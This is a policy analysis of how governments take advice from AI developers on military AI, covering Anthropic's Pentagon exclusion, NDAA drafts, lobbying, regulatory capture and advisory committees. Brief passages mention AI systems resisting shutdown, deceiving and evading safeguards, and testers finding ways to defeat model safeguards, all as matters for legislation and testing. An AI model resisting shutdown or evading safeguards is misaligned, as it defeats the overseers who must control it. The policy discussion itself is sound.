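A developer that exercises a right to refuse keeps its product out of a use it objects to, and usually loses the sale. A developer that claims a right to be consulted asks officials to hear its reasons before they decide. In both cases, officials can still do what they planned unless nobody else can supply what they need.

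Elected authority is a good reason to deny a company a veto, but not to refuse to hear its views. Officials who hear Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and overrule them still exercise their full authority. Feaver's general also gives advice before he obeys. Elected authority can therefore support rejecting Anthropic's contract terms, but it doesn't by itself support excluding the company from a discussion about revising Directive 3000.09.

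Congress has already asked for this kind of consultation. In its defence policy act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on a security framework for AI systems, Basumallik and colleagues report. The act left the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower adoption against the security benefits.

The Pentagon might reply that no company has a right to a meeting, and that a company suing it is unlikely to be a candid adviser. Both points are fair, but doubts about candour are a separate objection and would apply equally to a supplier that hopes to win a large contract.

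### Limits written by legislators

Legislators could set the limits themselves. They are elected, and a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it used. A developer would then risk less business by supporting a limit, because rivals could not win the work by accepting the banned use. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put limits in the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

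The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record how it selected its targets.

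The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

These rules would still permit some of what Anthropic refuses. An operator who can stop a weapon doesn't have to approve each target. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific than rival Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance, Anthropic's other red line. The draft assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't directly address the existing waiver process.

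The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the department would have to update its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, within a year, with requirements for approval, testing and human involvement. It would also need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

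Legislation is slow, however. The fiscal 2026 act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will probably have replaced most of today's models by then. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful tool used by a small targeting team could go unassessed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed limits on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them.

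Legislators also need facts that developers often learn first, while training their models. In June, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) singled out systems that have "demonstrated the capability to resist shutdown". A Senate bill, S. 4656, lists deception and evasion of safeguards among the model behaviours that could endanger the Pentagon's work (GovInfo).

Neither version of the NDAA had become law by 3 December. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version over the Iran war and the level of spending. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the NDAA,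 with votes expected the following week, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Reed, whose proposal shaped the Senate's rules on AI, is in line to chair the committee that would then start again.

Congress itself has also used the NDAA to exclude suppliers. The fiscal 2019 act effectively banned the government from using certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act banned products from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Congress made those choices openly, by statute, whereas Hegseth designated Anthropic under general powers.

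Field mentions new supply-chain-risk frameworks among this year's reforms, but Legal 500's list of major unsettled issues doesn't include when the Pentagon may bar an American company over its contract terms. If Congress limits military AI but leaves the two supply-chain laws unchanged, a developer that wants stricter limits than the new statute could still be designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was.

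## Concentrated influence and regulatory capture

Legislators who write limits on military AI will depend on developers for many of the facts. The same companies lobby those legislators, hire their former staff and help pay for campaigns for and against them. A government that asks developers for advice could therefore end up serving their interests, whether it consults one company or all of them.

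### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulated industries to protect the public. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938. The existing airlines gained a great deal from this, while each passenger lost a little on each fare, so the airlines had much more reason to lobby.

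Later scholars extended the idea to rules that are too weak. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That definition would include a company that persuaded an official not to make a mistake. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which capture occurs only when a policy goes against the public interest because the industry influenced policymakers.

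On this definition, lobbying is not necessarily capture, since it may fail or lead to a better law. Good advice that happens to suit a company is not capture either. For example, a developer with excellent security might urge the government to make every developer protect its models from theft. The rule would cost the developer's rivals more, but the public would also gain if it prevented thefts.

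Capture is hard to identify because people disagree about the public interest. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. People may see capture in a strict law or a lax one, depending on whether they think AI needs few rules or fear it.

A single firm captures policy when a rule favours it over its rivals at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues' interviewees brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. An industry captures policy when a rule suits all its members, for example by limiting their liability to people their products harm. Companies have a reason to expose a rule that favours a rival, but not a rule that benefits them all.

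Anthropic's rivals benefited from its exclusion by taking over its Pentagon work, but that doesn't show they caused it. According to the court records, the decision arose from Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth and Michael.

### How companies gain influence

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

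| Route | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or hire the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or pick the flattering ones | 9 |
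| Status | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical skill | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor or otherwise influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies or their leaders give money or favours | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about companies' influence. The majority feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. One of the three said developers weren't yet seeking that advantage because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is now much weaker, as Anthropic's share sale showed.

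The sample was small and not random, and the interviews recorded which routes experts thought important, not how far each one changed policy. They also took place before Trump returned to office and before AI companies spent heavily on elections, so they are best read as an early account of those routes. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 more recent news articles about four events and matched 249 cases to known patterns of capture. The count suggests the behaviour is common, but journalists write about the striking cases, and a company can follow a known pattern without getting what it wants.

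### Lobbying in 2026

US companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table's figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, republished the first-quarter figures.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
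| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts Google's first-quarter spending at only $2.9 million, perhaps because it left out other parts of Alphabet.

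Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's figure is not strictly comparable with the other two because Nvidia used a different accounting method.

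Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded, has spent more on lobbying this year than OpenAI, which the Pentagon accepted. Both have spent far less than Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying spending shows a company's effort but not its success, and that a filing lists the subjects a company raised without giving its position on them. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on the advanced chips that Nvidia sells, so the two companies probably spent some of their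 money supporting opposing policies.

Companies lobby for government help as well as against rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the *Financial Times* that the lobbying campaign was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Some gifts never appear in lobbying reports. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

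### The midterm elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the November elections. Both include super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The funding figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

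| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Money raised | $125 million, from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

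Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. It did worse in close races. AI-linked groups spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

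The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost, and Scripps News reports that he blamed AI "oligarchs". His defeat is poor evidence that industry money decided the race, because Public First outspent Leading the Future.

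Such spending could still influence legislators who never become targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the committee wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers so that they would not take risks on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This effect is impossible to count, because it includes bills that legislators decided not to write. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 opinion piece, was sceptical of the approach, arguing that there was little evidence that the crypto industry's super PAC, which the AI committees copied, had swung elections.

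By autumn, both networks had largely stopped spending. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that they put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future thought money worked better in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Another explanation is public opinion, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

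Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit, which is nearly four times what the two networks spent together. He cares about many issues besides AI, so the full amount should not be counted as AI spending. He also got less than he wanted for the money. He spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Some of the winning Democrats had campaigned against the industry and now promise to investigate it.

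### Moving between companies and government

People who move between developers and government take their knowledge and friendships with them. The government gains from hiring someone who has built an AI model. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to offend it.

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the army on new technology. Elon Musk led Trump's Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025 while his own companies held federal contracts. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

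Developers recruit from government too. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. Anthropic's Biden-era hires had annoyed Trump's officials, and in February 2026 it gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House.

These ties are good evidence of access but much weaker evidence of capture. A rule that keeps a reserve officer away from his employer's contracts deals with the most obvious conflict, but he can still influence the army's view of what it needs. An officer who has spent his career building software may think the army needs better software when a sergeant would think it needs more mechanics.

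Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024. One expected it to grow once AI rules existed, possibly to the scale seen in the defence industry, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

### Whether companies control the information

Legal scholars call it "information capture" when well-funded companies gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

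Comments from businesses had fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation. Compared with business comments of the same length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations, those from civil society groups 2.3 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own research, but 64% of the research they cited from their own organisations had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

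Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a reasonable reading, but citations are only one kind of evidence. A developer's most useful information is often its own test results, which it can describe without citing anything or share in a private meeting. Many of the businesses in the study also don't train AI models. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

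Comments may also come too late to matter much. A study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may be before anyone drafts a law, when large companies can influence how officials see the problem.

### Using safety research to argue against rules

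Companies can shape that early stage through safety research as well as lobbying. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies talk about tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers present these tests as rigorous and promise to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. They also describe the science of testing as young. In 2024 Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the government to concentrate on improving the tests.

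Yew and Judge argue that the two claims reinforce each other. The claim that the tests are rigorous makes voluntary promises based on them look sufficient, and the claim that the science is young makes binding rules look premature. Developers also fund some of the outside research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more authoritative. Companies have used other technical ideas in similar ways. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing the software's importance to innovation, and the final Act included an exemption.

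Yew and Judge draw on company statements, laws and earlier research. This evidence shows that companies made arguments that served their interests, but not that legislators would have passed stricter laws without those arguments. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. The companies' two claims can both be true, because a test may be good enough to justify caution but too crude to write into a statute.

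One way to tell a real concern from a delaying tactic is to ask what law the company would accept once the science improves, and then see whether it accepts such a law. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California safety law, in 2025 and now recommends third-party oversight of frontier developers, which suggests it was not only stalling. This evidence is not conclusive, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

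### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about the dangers of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

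Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them. He said the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

That exemption is a good answer to Stigler's version of the charge, in which established firms use regulation to keep out new ones. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces their competitors to match it. SB 53 partly fits this description, since Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before the law passed. But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals.

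Sacks could have made a stronger case about export controls. Tighter controls on advanced chips would slow Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic. Amodei supports the controls on national security grounds, and he may be right. But because Anthropic would profit from them, officials have a reason to check his argument with someone who wouldn't.

The charge also has no federal result to support it. In the following year, Anthropic lost its defence work and the president promised not to limit AI development. However, Sacks accused the company of having a strategy, and the lack of a result does not show that it had none.

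Sacks had interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist, and the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI, a report he disputed. Wei and colleagues had already warned that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser. Officials should therefore examine Sacks's claim as carefully as they would Anthropic's, though his interests are no reason to dismiss it.

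### The same charge against companies that oppose rules

Critics accuse companies that oppose regulation of capturing policy by keeping it weak. According to Infobae, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. That is wrong for elections, at least, because Anthropic gave half of the money raised by Public First, which supports regulation.

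A better version of the charge concerns state laws, which Leading the Future's donors want to replace with one national system. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government give companies regulatory relief in return for their cooperation, according to Exame. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee that year, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

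The order gave these donors much of what they wanted, and the sequence of events looks bad. But Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Trump had opposed strict AI rules since his first week back in office and might have signed the order anyway. Better evidence would be text that a donor had drafted, or an official who changed position after meeting a donor. The same standard should apply to Anthropic and the state laws it supports.

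### Two California bills as a test

Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. Its early text also gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

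The companies' support doesn't show that they captured anything. It is compatible with good bills that happen to suit them and with bad bills that they helped to weaken. An investigator would need to look at what the bills do and how they came to do it:

| What to check | Suggests capture | Suggests good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Certification blocks lawsuits without making models safer | Injured people can still sue |
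| Choice of auditor | Developers pick and pay their auditors and can switch to lenient ones | Someone independent assigns the auditors |
| Cost | Small firms face the same fixed costs as large ones | Duties increase with a company's size or its models' risks |
| Drafting history | The text became weaker after meetings with developers, with no public reason | Changes fixed problems that independent experts had also found |
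| Results | Auditors rarely find fault although incidents continue | Auditors find problems and companies fix them |

The drafting history matters most for proving capture because it is the only direct evidence of whether the companies caused the outcome. The other items can show that a bill is bad, but legislators can write a bad bill without the companies' influence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a reasonable case for relying on private certifiers. It argues that a central AI regulator would be a tempting target for many interest groups besides developers, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies that AI threatens. It adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

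But companies can capture private certifiers too. Yew and Judge compare AI testers to the credit-rating agencies that assessed banks' bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. If several certifiers competed for developers' fees, the most lenient one could attract the most business. AB 1405's rules on auditors might therefore matter more than SB 813's certification system, if the rules keep auditors financially independent of the companies they examine.

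### Whether adding developers solves the problem

Including more developers can offset one developer's advantage. If Anthropic told Congress that only models on a developer's own servers were safe, Meta would have good reason to challenge the claim, since it has let people download its models. If Nvidia said that export controls do nothing for security, Anthropic could answer with evidence. An official who heard from only one company in either dispute would be more likely to miss the weakness in its case. The fight over Bores shows that rivalry between developers can extend to elections.

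Including developers with differing positions doesn't help where their interests coincide. OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter for antitrust protection when competitors share information, according to Infobae. Every developer would benefit from this protection, which could help them warn each other about attacks but could also help them coordinate in ways that hurt customers. Anthropic lobbied on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay electricity costs that now fall on households. Developers may differ over the details of such a bill, but none represents the households. Adding advisers who lean the same way can make a majority less reliable, as the earlier calculation of shared bias showed.

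A larger group of developers might even increase the industry's influence. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the biggest channel of influence by far was "industry consensus", because governments often defer to it.

Excluding a developer would not solve this either. Without Anthropic, officials would hear less support for strict rules and tight export controls, but would still hear from every other company that wants limited liability. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government, funding researchers independently of industry and giving civil society groups earlier access to policymakers. These measures would help no matter which developers take part, because they give officials some way to check claims that all the companies agree on.

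## Rules for taking part, and hard cases

Governments already have ways to take advice from AI companies while still making the decisions themselves. They can control who sits on a committee, let everyone comment on a draft, test companies' claims, or give seats to people outside the industry. Each has worked in some cases and failed in others.

### Balanced committees

In the US, the main safeguard is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers most groups that the president or an agency sets up to get advice from outsiders. These groups must file a charter, announce their meetings in advance, normally hold them in public and release their records. Their membership must also be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Agencies have to write a plan to achieve this balance, as the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) stressed in a lawsuit over Musk's influence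 on the Department of Government Efficiency.

In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Act's openness rules covered the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

Judges find balance harder to enforce. The fullest discussion is in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Attorney General William Barr had set up a commission on policing with 18 members, all current or former law-enforcement officials. The government argued that the Act did not apply and that courts had no standard for judging balance, but it hardly tried to defend the commission as balanced. Judge John Bates rejected both arguments. He accepted that "fairly balanced" is imprecise, but wrote that it gives guidance at least in extreme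 cases. He stopped the commission's work and told it to publish nothing until it complied with the Act.

Most appeals courts that have considered the question agree that people can sue over a committee's balance. The Ninth Circuit, however, declined to judge balance in a dispute about trade committees. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, Judge Smith (2008) wrote that the relevant laws contained no meaningful standard for the court to apply, though he called the ruling narrow. His worry is reasonable, because an AI committee could be unbalanced between large and small companies, or between open and closed models, and no committee can balance everything.

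| Committee | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's survey of federal spending (1983) | It consisted of business leaders | Upheld, because the president wanted expertise in managing large organisations |
| Food-safety committee (1989) | It had no consumer advocates | Upheld; one judge thought a technical committee didn't need them, another that courts couldn't decide |
| Trade committees (2008) | They had no public-health members | The court declined to judge |
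| Barr's policing commission (2020) | It had only law-enforcement officials | Halted |

Plaintiffs have challenged administrations of both parties. In *Young v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, the plaintiffs objected to how the Biden administration had remade the Environmental Protection Agency's advisory committees, and they lost on the one committee the court considered.

These decisions would make it hard to challenge PCAST, the president's science council, even though its membership is unusually narrow. Eight of the 15 people who served on it in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Almost all of the 13 members named in March have run large technology companies or start-ups.

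In October, Trump's AI task force asked this council to report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last subject partly concerns whether companies like the members' own can be trusted. The government could answer, as it did in 1983, that it wanted business expertise. Courts are also more reluctant to overrule a president's choice of advisers than an agency's. But the White House can fix the problem without a court order by adding members, since the council may have up to 24.

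The Act's balance rule protects unions and consumer groups better than it protects a developer with unusual views. In the 1989 case, Judge Harry Edwards thought courts should infer a member's viewpoint from his background and job, without examining his personal opinions. On that approach, Anthropic and Meta both represent industry, so a committee that includes one doesn't need the other. An official who announced that he would admit only one point of view would still clearly break the law.

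The Act also has a large gap, because it exempts a committee whose members are all federal officials, even if outsiders join its discussions without a vote. This would cover the AI task force if no outsider is a member. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports a White House promise that the task force would engage with consumer groups and civil-liberties advocates as well as developers. On 3 December the task force's chairs and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the September accord, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the exemption applies, the Act did not require the chairs to give consumer groups a say in those deadlines.

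Even a successful lawsuit may come too late. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law when it assembled a group to write about climate science, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government had already stopped contesting the violation.

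But the administration had used the group's report months earlier, when it proposed to withdraw the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The proposal cited the report 22 times, according to *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a press release from the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued. More than 85 of the scientists left out of the group published a rebuttal, but they could no longer influence the draft.

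### Europe's code of practice

The European Union let outsiders take part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary and describes one way for developers of these models to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on successive drafts. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

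Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral signed all three chapters.

The process held up well against these refusals. Meta could not block the code, and because the AI Act still applies to Meta, the company must show that it complies in another way. Officials could also see from xAI's partial signature which duties the company objected to, which a single yes or no would not have shown. The White House accord of September 2026 hid such differences.

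Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the drafting favored developers over people outside the industry. They said developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while other participants mostly had large online meetings.

The code was for developers to use, so the drafters had good reason to ask them what would work. But campaigners also lost ground on what the code says. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the severe risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The final list omits it and has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The change suited developers, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Published minutes of the separate workshops would have made it easier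 to tell whether they did.

The AI Act also created a permanent Advisory Forum, whose membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. It held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The code had come out 16 months earlier, so the forum can influence how the Commission applies or revises the code but not how the experts wrote it.

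### Testing agreements

Tests let officials check a developer's claims instead of trusting or discounting them. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US testing centre rely on voluntary agreements. Their scientists report what they find, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

Some of this work has led companies to fix flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI said the US centre had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said it redesigned Claude's safeguards because government testers had found a general method of defeating them. Both accounts come from the companies, which have less reason to publicise findings they ignored.

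A good test is also useful when developers disagree, because it can reveal a model's flaws regardless of the company's views on regulation. But tests can miss a lot. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings researchers tried. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about a model than failing one.

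Politics can also affect who tests what. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly pressed Meta in June to join the American scheme. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to have new models reviewed in the US before the British institute tested them. One security argument for this is that the models may reveal new ways to attack American computers. But the British testers are most useful as an independent check, and they can find less if they get a model just before its release.

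A government could also use tests to punish a developer it dislikes, by trying harder to find faults in that company's model. The US centre could better protect itself from suspicion of doing this by publishing its methods and applying them to every developer. The White House's secrecy about its testing framework makes the suspicion harder to dispel.

### Seats for people outside the industry

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for outsiders in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators often get the best results by cooperating with a company that mostly obeys the rules, but that cooperation can slide into capture when the regulator starts overlooking violations. They would therefore add a public-interest group as a third party, with three powers:

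1. It sees all the information the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat when the regulator negotiates with the company.
3. It can take the company to court if the regulator doesn't.

A company then gains less from winning over the regulator, because the group can discover the favour and act on it. The group might also get too close to the company, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. They recognised that a zealous group could sue over trivial breaches and destroy cooperation that was benefiting the public.

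Giving a campaign group all the information would be risky in AI, because a full test report might explain how to make a weapon. A government could instead give a few of the group's experts security clearances, as it does with the companies' engineers.

Governments have mostly offered something weaker. Canada has set up at least four advisory councils on AI, according to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, a Canadian Press report from October 2026. Labour unions make up most of the council on AI and labour. But the newest council, whose agenda the prime minister helps to set, draws on experts in AI, economics and business, and none of the members named in the report is a union official. Separate councils guarantee unions a hearing on jobs, but could also keep them out of decisions about what the government builds and buys.

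Public comments reach even fewer people. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations on AI in three countries.

| Country | Subject | Responses | Largest group of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 510, of which 447 were public | Individuals, 36% of the public ones |
| US | Models that anyone can download | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia | A plan for ethical and sustainable AI | 73 | Academics, 57.5% |

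None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to the comments they received. Their evidence is better on who took part than on whether the comments influenced policy. For example, many anonymous Americans defended open models, and in July 2024 the agency that had asked for comments recommended against restricting these models for the time being, but officials may have already held that view. A short published answer to each main argument would let readers tell whether the comments had changed officials' minds.

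The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) suggests borrowing drug development's established ways of involving the public. When AI helps decide who gets a benefit or a loan, this could work better than an open call for comments, because the people affected know how a wrong decision harms them. They would have less to add on security questions, such as whether a foreign spy could steal a model.

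### Google leaves and comes back

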